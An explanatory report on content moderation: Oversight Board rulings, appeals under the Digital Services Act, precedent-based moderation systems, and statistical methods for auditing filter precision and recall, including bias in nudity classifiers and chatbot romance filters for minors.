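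The Board restored the Himba posts and upheld the decision to keep the party's post. It split over the newspaper's post, which illustrated an article about Mayan parenting with a photograph of a bare-chested Karo woman from Ethiopia. The majority ordered the picture removed because it misrepresented her culture, while the minority saw a minor mistake in a post of public interest. The Board recommended that Meta publish an exception for Indigenous customs but leave its specialists to apply it. Users would then know what the exception is, but their posts would still have to reach a specialist to benefit from it.

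#### The Board's position in 2026

The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table last updated in August 2026, shows that the Board is still active and that Meta still promises a public reply within 60 days. A year after its first reply, Meta was still "assessing feasibility" of the exception for Indigenous women. It had given the same answer to a proposal to stop reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions. In August it declined to explain how it weighs the factors that make a prohibited post newsworthy enough to keep.

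These entries are a reason to be cautious about summary figures. Meta (2023) reported committing to implement, or explore the feasibility of implementing, 78% of the Board's recommendations. When Meta commits only to exploring a change, moderators may keep applying the same policy for years.

The Board can now rule on urgent cases within 48 hours, and it issues short summary decisions when Meta has already corrected a mistake. Summary decisions are binding but set no precedent. Full decisions still take much longer. For example, the Himba posts went up in July 2024, and the Board ruled on them in June 2025.

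### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act entitles European users to an explanation whether or not the Oversight Board selects their case. When a hosting service restricts someone's content as illegal or contrary to its terms, it must send them a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the law or term the company relied on, and how to challenge the decision. The user with the breast cancer post would have learned that software made the decision and which rule it had supposedly applied.

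Article 20 requires online platforms, except most small ones, to run a free complaints system. Users have at least six months to complain, and so do people who reported a post that the platform then left up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. Staff could still misread "suggestive", but they should at least be able to notice a caption about cancer.

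Under Article 21, a user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The service must be free or nearly free for users, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex disputes. The platform must engage in good faith, but it can reject the outcome, and the user can still go to court. Regulators have stronger powers over the system as a whole, including fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

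These rights mainly protect people whose own content a service restricts. They would probably not help the girl in the hospital, because the filter withheld a message written by the chatbot, and she may never have known the message existed.

#### Why overturn rates mislead

It is tempting to treat the share of appeals that succeed as a platform's error rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform removes a million posts and 20,000 of those removals, or 2%, are wrong. Users appeal against 30% of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones, which makes 6,000 and 9,800 appeals. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the overturn rate is

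$$\frac{6{,}000}{6{,}000 + 9{,}800} \approx 38\%$$

That is nineteen times the true error rate, yet 14,000 wrongly removed posts stay down because nobody appealed. If clearer statements of reasons persuaded half of the users with hopeless cases not to appeal, the overturn rate would rise to 55%, even though the platform had made no more mistakes. Outside bodies hear from an even less typical group, the users who persisted after the first refusal, and the Oversight Board deliberately picks difficult or important cases. Estimating the overall error rate requires a random sample of all decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.

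Reversing a moderation decision shows only that a second decider disagreed with the first. In *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*, Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues studied a platform that received about 720,000 posts a month and found that its readings of the law differed considerably from their own. They concluded that it was removing lawful posts and missing illegal ones. They may well be right, since they include legal scholars and moderators rarely have legal training, but two lawyers could also disagree on a real boundary case.

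### Deciding by precedent

An appeal would be more useful if its result also settled similar cases. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) proposed giving moderators past decisions to follow instead of general rules. Their software retrieves the past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new case. A person or a language model then marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable (in legal terms, adopts or distinguishes it). The decisions in the precedents determine the result.

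They tested the method on comments from three Reddit communities and on toxicity ratings from two groups of people, 95 participants in all. Each decision drew on 15 past cases. Compared with written guidelines, precedents improved accuracy in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for language models. Accuracy meant matching what that community or group had decided. Past decisions naturally help predict other decisions by the same people, so the experiment does not show that the decisions were fair or consistent with the community's published rules.

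After choosing their precedents, the human participants also gave a final answer that did not have to follow them. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free answers were not significantly better than answers based on guidelines. People were good at recognising which cases were alike but often departed from what those cases implied. In the fifth group, a Reddit community where users ask whether they have behaved badly, binding precedents brought no significant gain, but people who used the cases only as examples did 20 points better than with guidelines. Chen and Zhang suspect that the community's lenient moderation explains the difference.

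#### A library that votes

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a much larger system they built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The twenty senior moderators described in the first section labelled its starting cases. Each stored case contains the original post, a structured summary, a list of numbers representing its meaning, a label, the reason for the label and a similarity threshold.

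For a new post, a model called NoteCap picks out six to eight revealing passages and summarises the main claim, topic and style. The system then finds the 16 stored cases closest in meaning. Each case has a similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label if the new post passes it. The post gets the label with the most votes. Cases whose risk is only implicit have higher thresholds, so they count only when the match is very close. If no case qualifies, the system sends the post to a person.

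To change the policy, moderators search for the affected cases and revise their labels and reasons, without retraining the model. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. They added four exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of a single individual, and these changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

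| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Class-RAG, a trained model that also retrieves examples | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |

CaseLaw barely declined, which is impressive for a change affecting a fifth of the posts. But much of its lead after the change probably comes from the revised labels. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in the library needed new labels. A fairer test would retrain the rival models on the same revised labels and compare the cost. CaseLaw avoids retraining, but experts still have to decide what the new policy means for thousands of old posts.

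It also needs a large and varied library. With 1,000 cases, its average F1 was 64.0%, compared with 83.8% with 40,000. When three-quarters of the 40,000 cases had near-duplicates in the library, the score fell to 69.5%. A small chatbot company with a few hundred labelled conversations could not expect results like those in the table.

#### How far the comparison with common law holds

In common-law countries, judges follow earlier decisions of higher courts, and the reasons for a decision determine how far it reaches. Suppose a library of chatbot replies returns five qualifying cases for a vote on the hospital reply. Three are labeled "violation" because a chatbot playing a boyfriend wished it could hold the user's hand, and two are labeled "allowed" because a chatbot comforted a frightened child. A majority vote would block the reply, three to two. A judge would distinguish the first three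 cases, because the chatbot's role made those replies romantic and nobody had set up such a role in the hospital.

Chen and Zhang's method leaves room for that step. A reviewer could mark the three boyfriend cases as not applicable, and the remaining two would allow the reply. But the reviewer does not have to explain why, so the next one may see only that the cases differ, not which difference mattered. CaseLaw's thresholds filter cases more crudely, by excluding those too far away in meaning. Two posts can have very similar wording and still differ in the one fact that matters legally, such as consent. Auditors can read the stored reasons, but those reasons do not affect the decision.

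Courts also rank rulings by authority, so one supreme court ruling outweighs a hundred contrary rulings by trial courts. If a library only counts votes, many copies of one labeller's mistake can outvote a carefully reasoned correction. Lu and colleagues advise keeping cases distinct and labels balanced, which reduces this risk. A company could also give rulings from its policy team or an appeal body priority over ordinary labels.

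The Oversight Board is closer to a court in that it publishes reasons, discusses its earlier decisions and records dissent. But Meta extends a ruling to other posts only if they are "identical content with parallel context" and it finds doing so feasible. A breast cancer picture containing different photographs and a Polish caption might not qualify. To protect that picture too, somebody has to turn the Board's reasons into a boundary ruling or new training labels.

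### Whose judgement should count

Someone has to make the final decision about which cases are alike, and there are at least four serious candidates. The argument for experts is that they apply a policy consistently and can explain their decisions. Most people whose posts are removed would rather be judged by a trained reviewer than by an untrained stranger. But being good at applying a policy doesn't give experts the authority to choose its aims. Meta's reviewers, for example, could become very good at spotting covered breasts without getting any better at judging whether a fundraiser for surgery is sexual.

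Affected communities know of harms that a policy team may overlook. In *Gender identity and nudity*, the Board drew on 130 public comments, many from transgender, non-binary and female users who described similar mistakes. *Misgendered During Moderation* (Mayworm, Albert and Haimson, 2024) analysed 83 of these comments and found overwhelming criticism of Meta's nudity policy. The best objection to relying on affected communities is that a community seldom has one view or an obvious spokesperson. Some commenters wanted clearer guidelines, others wanted gender-neutral wording, and others wanted Meta to stop treating nudity differently by gender. Of the 130 comments, 97 came from the United States and Canada. In the case about Indigenous women, the Board received only three comments that it could consider. Lonely teenagers and worried parents are both affected by romantic chatbots, and they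 might well want opposite rules.

Democratic lawmakers have a better claim to settle such conflicts because voters can remove them. They are also the only possible decision-makers who can bind every company. But a majority can be hostile to the people whose speech is at stake, and a legislature could order the removal of the pictures that the Board restored. Lawmakers also tend to leave difficult cases undecided, as Washington's did with "suggestive dialogue", so deferring to them often leaves the company to decide.

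Local juries apply community standards under *Miller*, so ordinary people interpret the words that depend on their judgement. Online, it is hard to decide which community is local. A visitor photographed the Himba women in Namibia and posted the picture on an American service used worldwide. A jury of Himba women might find nothing sexual in it, while jurors elsewhere might be shocked.

The most defensible arrangement is for lawmakers to choose the aim, policy writers to draft the boundary rulings after hearing from the people affected, and trained reviewers to apply them. Lawmakers should choose the aim because it is a choice between competing interests, and voters should be able to reverse it. An outside body should be able to overturn a ruling and publish its reasons, since the people who wrote a policy are poorly placed to notice its mistakes. Under Washington's chatbot law, that body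 will be a court. But the law has no penalty for withholding harmless replies, so the court will hear from families whose children received romantic messages and probably never from the girl in the hospital.

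## Auditing whether the filter enforces the policy

An auditor has to check a sample of all the chatbot's replies, including those the filter let through, to find mistakes that nobody complains about, such as a romantic message that a lonely boy enjoyed.

An audit should answer four questions separately, because a failure at each point needs a different repair.

| Question | Example of failure | How to check |
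|---|---|---|
| **Does the policy match the law?** | An image service in England copies the American list of body parts, so its policy ignores bare buttocks, which English law covers. | A lawyer compares the policy with the statute. |
| **Do the labels match the policy?** | The romance policy allows lines from a published work, but labellers mark a chatbot's reading of Romeo as a violation. | People who know the policy well label a sample again without seeing the earlier answers. |
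| **Does the classifier match the labels?** | Labellers correctly mark "Your girlfriend says it's time for bed" as a violation, but the classifier scores it 0.1, perhaps because it resembles a bedtime reminder. | Engineers test the classifier on labelled items that it did not see in training. |
| **Does the action match the classifier's output?** | The classifier scores a declaration of love at 0.95, but the chatbot sends it anyway because nobody connected the filter to the voice version. | The auditor compares the logged scores with what users received. |

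A single overall figure can hide any of these failures. In the earlier example based on Meta's chatbot standards, the filter caught 96% of what the labellers called violations but only 44% of what the law prohibited. An auditor who checked the classifier only against its labels would have passed it, and reporting only the 44% would not have shown that the problem was in the labels.

### Finding what the filter missed

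Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because the auditor can check a sample of flagged chats. Recall is much harder, because the missed violations are scattered among a huge number of harmless chats.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter flags 20,000 of one million chats. Auditors check 500 of the flagged chats and find that 300 really violate the policy, which suggests about 12,000 correct flags in all. They also check 1,000 of the 980,000 unflagged chats and find two violations, which suggests about 1,960 misses. The estimated recall is

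$$\frac{12{,}000}{12{,}000 + 1{,}960} \approx 86\%$$

That figure depends heavily on two chats. If the auditors had drawn only one of them, the estimate would have been 92%. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged chats that violate the policy, roughly the range of rates that fit the sample reasonably well, runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%. The filter may therefore have missed between 240 and 7,100 violations, and its recall could be anywhere from 98% down to 63%. This range doesn't include the smaller uncertainty about the flagged chats.

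A larger sample of unflagged chats would narrow it. If auditors checked 10,000 and found 20 violations, the range would shrink to roughly 80% to 91%. To estimate the number of misses to within 20% either way, they would need about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \times \frac{1-p}{p} = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.998}{0.002} \approx 48{,}000$$

labels, where $p$ is the share of unflagged chats that violate the policy.

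Auditors can save effort by sampling more heavily where they expect misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) describes a method that sorts unflagged items into bands by a classifier's score, has people label a random sample from each band, and weights the results by band size. A poor classifier makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate. In a simulation on news comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling.

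The reduction in labels could be larger for romance. If the highest-scoring 5% of unflagged chats contained 90% of the misses, a sample divided well between those chats and the rest would need only about 13,000 labels. But the auditors must still sample the low-scoring chats. The chat in which a chatbot courted a boy through 300 innocuous messages would probably score low, so an audit of only the highest-scoring unflagged chats would overlook it, as the filter did.

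Pinterest uses a related method to estimate how often its users see prohibited content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples posts daily, favouring those with many views and high risk scores, and then corrects the estimate for that bias. A language model labels the sample for less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Pinterest compares the model's labels with those of human experts before relying on them, and keeps checking afterwards.

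Dobi and colleagues warn that when violations are rare, a labeller's false alarms distort the result far more than its misses do. If $m$ is the measured rate of violations, $r$ the labeller's recall and $f$ its rate of false alarms, the true rate is

$$\frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

In the chat example, $m$ is 0.2%. If the labeller has 90% recall and wrongly marks one harmless chat in a thousand, the true rate is about 0.11%. The filter then missed about 1,090 chats instead of 1,960, and its estimated recall rises from 86% to 92%. At Pinterest, experts who check the labeller's false alarms usually find content close to the policy line, so a few boundary cases can noticeably change a recall estimate.

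### Scoring a disputed category

When competent readers disagree about what counts as romantic, an auditor can report the filter's score under each reasonable reading. Suppose the auditors check 500 flagged chats and 10,000 unflagged ones, and sort them like this:

| | Clear violations | Boundary cases | Clearly harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sample | 240 | 120 | 140 |
| Unflagged sample | 8 | 40 | 9,952 |

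The company's boundary rulings treat 60 of the flagged boundary cases and 12 of the unflagged ones as violations. Scaled up to the full million chats, the results are:

| Reading of "romantic" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: clear violations only | 48% | 92% |
| The company's rulings | 60% | 86% |
| Broad: all boundary cases as well | 72% | 75% |

A company that published only the middle row would hide how much the results depend on its own rulings. A regulator who reads the law broadly would want to know that the filter misses a quarter of the violations, and a parent worried about harmless chats being flagged would want to know that more than half of the flags are wrong on the narrow reading.

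The auditor should also report the boundary cases separately. By the company's rulings, half of the boundary cases that the filter flagged were harmless, and it missed about a third of those it should have caught. The filter caught 92% of clear violations, which suggests that the company should focus on clearer rulings and more labelled boundary cases. The company should also publish the rulings, so that people who disagree with one can work out how much it affects the score. If the worked examples could help people evade the filter, the company can leave them out.

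*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) reports results separately for each rule, using pictures that break the rule and similar pictures that narrowly comply. Precision was 84.8% for a rule about knees and 100% for one about breasts, a difference that an average would hide. The researchers also replaced a rule against people in swimwear or underwear spreading their legs "in a suggestive way" with a limit of 90 degrees, and the model became much more accurate. However, the new rule would flag a swimmer stretching beside a pool and allow a suggestive pose at 80 degrees.

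### Slurs that a community has reclaimed

People sometimes use slurs for their own group with pride or affection, and a filter that reacts to the word will remove these posts along with the abuse. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) reports an audit of how moderation systems handle this. The audit used 300 posts, 100 each for an anti-Black, an anti-gay and an anti-woman slur. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

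The audit covered four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and AllenAI's WildGuard), four general language models, and Perspective API, an older scoring service that is closing. Their agreement with the community's majority labels was poor, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses of slurs, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only with a longer prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Nearly all the systems did worst on the anti-Black slur.

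Chance and Chang also read the systems' written policies, which helps separate policy errors from enforcement errors. Llama Guard 3's policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for characteristics such as race. An affectionate greeting between friends does neither, so flagging it looks like an enforcement error. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so somebody needs to rule on cases that fit both descriptions. WildGuard's documentation lists hate speech without defining it, and its output doesn't show which category it applied, so outsiders can't tell which kind of error it made.

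Filling ShieldGemma's gap improved its recognition of reclaimed language, but much of the gain came from flagging less of everything. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for abusive ones.

The audit asked community members to assume that the author belonged to the group, but its short prompt didn't tell the models this. The longer prompt did, and it also added definitions. Some of the disagreement under the short prompt may therefore reflect a missing fact rather than poor judgement, and the definitions may not be why some models improved with the longer prompt. The results are also limited because WildGuard was built to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and several of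 the general models are now old.

An audit of a romance filter would have the same flaw if its labellers knew that the chatbot was playing a grandmother but the classifier's input didn't include this.

### Nudity and "racy" pictures

For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools sold by Google, Microsoft and Amazon that score how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is. Microsoft's tool gave two women in underwear a raciness score of 96% and two men in underwear 14%. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence. One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, scored below 22% with a bare chest and 97% after putting on a bra.

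The bra test is the most informative because Mauro changed one detail and kept the person the same. The other pictures were striking examples rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often the tools made such mistakes. Microsoft replied that its initial results did not suggest a disproportionate rate of false alarms for women. The Guardian also quoted the researcher Abeba Birhane, who said there could be no "single uncontested definition of raciness". If she is right, the auditor has to state which definition they are using before calling any score a mistake.

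A larger audit a year later, *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024), tested three filters on more than 22,000 ordinary pictures of people. All three wrongly flagged women more often than men, by nearly 18 percentage points in the worst case. They also wrongly flagged people with lighter skin and younger people more often. On 11,685 pictures without any people, the filter with the 18-point gap wrongly flagged only one, so it seems to have associated people, and especially women, with sexual content. But every picture in the test was supposed to be safe, so the audit measured false alarms and not misses, and a filter that flagged nothing would have had a perfect score.

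Newer models can still have this problem. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) used one of the same sets of pictures to compare older filters with models that read images and explain their decisions. Two of the models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women, so a company needs to test the particular model it uses instead of assuming that the bias always runs in one direction.

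Sometimes the bias is in the policy. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on an image filter, defines its "Sexy" category to include pictures of undressed people covering their nipples or genitals with their hands, but only "in the case of women". A classifier that applied this definition perfectly would still treat men and women differently, so retraining it would be pointless unless somebody first changed the definition.

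Filters can also make errors when they lack context. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, found that three filters treated artistic nudes differently according to gender and artistic style, and that using text as well as the image improved classification. An auditor should therefore test the same picture with and without its caption. If the filter flags a picture of a breast examination in both cases, that points to a different fault than if it flags the picture only without the caption.

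### Chatbots that talk to minors

Researchers have tested how chatbots behave with teenagers more than they have tested the filters meant to stop romantic replies. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) produced 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. In about half of them, an added prompt told the chatbot that the user was aged 13 to 17 and that it should avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. But the scenarios concerned dangers such as suicide, unsafe medical advice and unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, so they are a poor test of the instruction about romance. Few of the simulated teenagers had a reason to invite a romantic reply.

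The design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could simulate a girl who asks a chatbot to be her boyfriend, one who asks for advice about a boy, and one who is rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet*. They could then change details that should not matter, such as whether the user is a boy or a girl. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, used altered text in a similar way to audit four commercial hate speech filters. They found that bias concerning women had mostly gone, but bias concerning LGBTQ+ people and people of colour remained.

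Real conversations supply harder cases. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) drew on parents' and experts' views on conversations between young people and companion chatbots. In one, a chatbot playing Percy Jackson, the hero of a children's book series, acted out waking up beside the young user. In another, a chatbot playing a real actor reassured a shy teenager about a first relationship. The second would divide labellers more because it mixes romance with advice.

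User reviews also provide evidence of failures. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes people who wanted friendship from the companion chatbot Replika and complained that it turned to romance or sex without prompting. Such complaints show that violations happen, but not how often. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, leaves for future work the question of how often the platform's chatbots become overtly sexual.

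None of these studies measured the precision or recall of a romance filter on minors' conversations, so the independent auditors that California's September law requires will have little published evidence to compare a company's results with.

### What companies have to disclose

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report twice a year and other services once a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. The largest platforms must also report accuracy for each official EU language, which matters because a filter may recognise courtship in English but miss it in Maltese.

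The Act does not define "accuracy". Wei and colleagues call the word open-textured and argue that it should mean precision and recall. They built a crude keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate on a set of news comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

In its standard reporting template, the EU now asks platforms for accuracy, precision and recall, and for the method used to calculate them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first results, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives the overall figures some platforms reported.

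| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

Facebook reported higher accuracy than TikTok, but by its own figures its system missed nearly half of the violations. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules and the software missed almost all of them. But YouTube may have counted something different from the other platforms, which would make the comparison meaningless. These figures also combine many kinds of violation, so they don't show how well any platform recognises intimate images.

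Compliance was also uneven. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the EU's public database, where platforms must record each moderation decision. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained only about 170,000. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram, treats such mismatches as possible signs of misreporting. They justify investigation, but they don't show whether any particular decision was wrong.

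The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on who decided which removals were correct. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the Act would let a company define accuracy as the share of decisions that were not overturned after a complaint. The company could then raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more complaints. Reviewing a random sample of removals would avoid this problem but cost more.

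Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose using complaints as a minimum count of mistakes rather than an estimate of the total. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on the original evidence, at least 4.7% were wrong, provided the reversals themselves were right. A company that had promised an error rate of no more than 3% would have broken its promise even if a third of the reversals were mistaken. Confirmed reports of missed violations also set an upper limit on recall. If a filter correctly flags 12,000 chats and the company confirms 3,000 missed violations that parents reported, the filter's recall can't exceed 80%.

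Counting reversals on appeal is a useful check because the company already has the numbers, but it can only reveal failure, since a low count may mean that few people complained. With a romance filter, nobody appeals the blocking of a reply they never saw, so the count could be zero however many harmless replies the filter blocked. The Act also doesn't require companies to set a target in advance, so there may be none to test against.

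### Protecting the people in the sample

Sampling 48,000 unflagged chats would give a good estimate of recall, but strangers would have to read thousands of private conversations with minors, almost all of them harmless. With intimate images, every extra viewer adds to the violation of the person pictured. Leu and colleagues also note that inspecting large numbers of harmful pictures damages reviewers' mental health. The EU's public database protects users by including information about decisions but not the content itself, which also prevents outside researchers from relabelling the items.

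Letting auditors work inside the company's systems and take only the counts with them would reduce the exposure. They would choose the sample themselves, so the company couldn't select the easy cases. Names, schools and other identifying details could usually be removed first, but the auditors would have to keep facts that the policy depends on, such as the user's age and the role the chatbot was playing.

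A language model could also label the sample, as at Pinterest, so that people read only the doubtful chats and a few of the rest, chosen at random. The random check is essential because the labelling model may miss the same violations as the filter, and the audit would then overstate the filter's recall.

Simulated conversations don't expose real children, and auditors can publish them. They work well for testing whether a classifier follows a particular ruling, but they can't show how often real chatbots break it. An auditor could therefore use thousands of simulated chats to test whether the classifier follows the rulings, and use real chats only to estimate how many violations the filter misses. Under the earlier assumptions, sampling by score would cut the number of real chats from about 48,000 to 13,000, and accepting a wider margin of error would cut it further.
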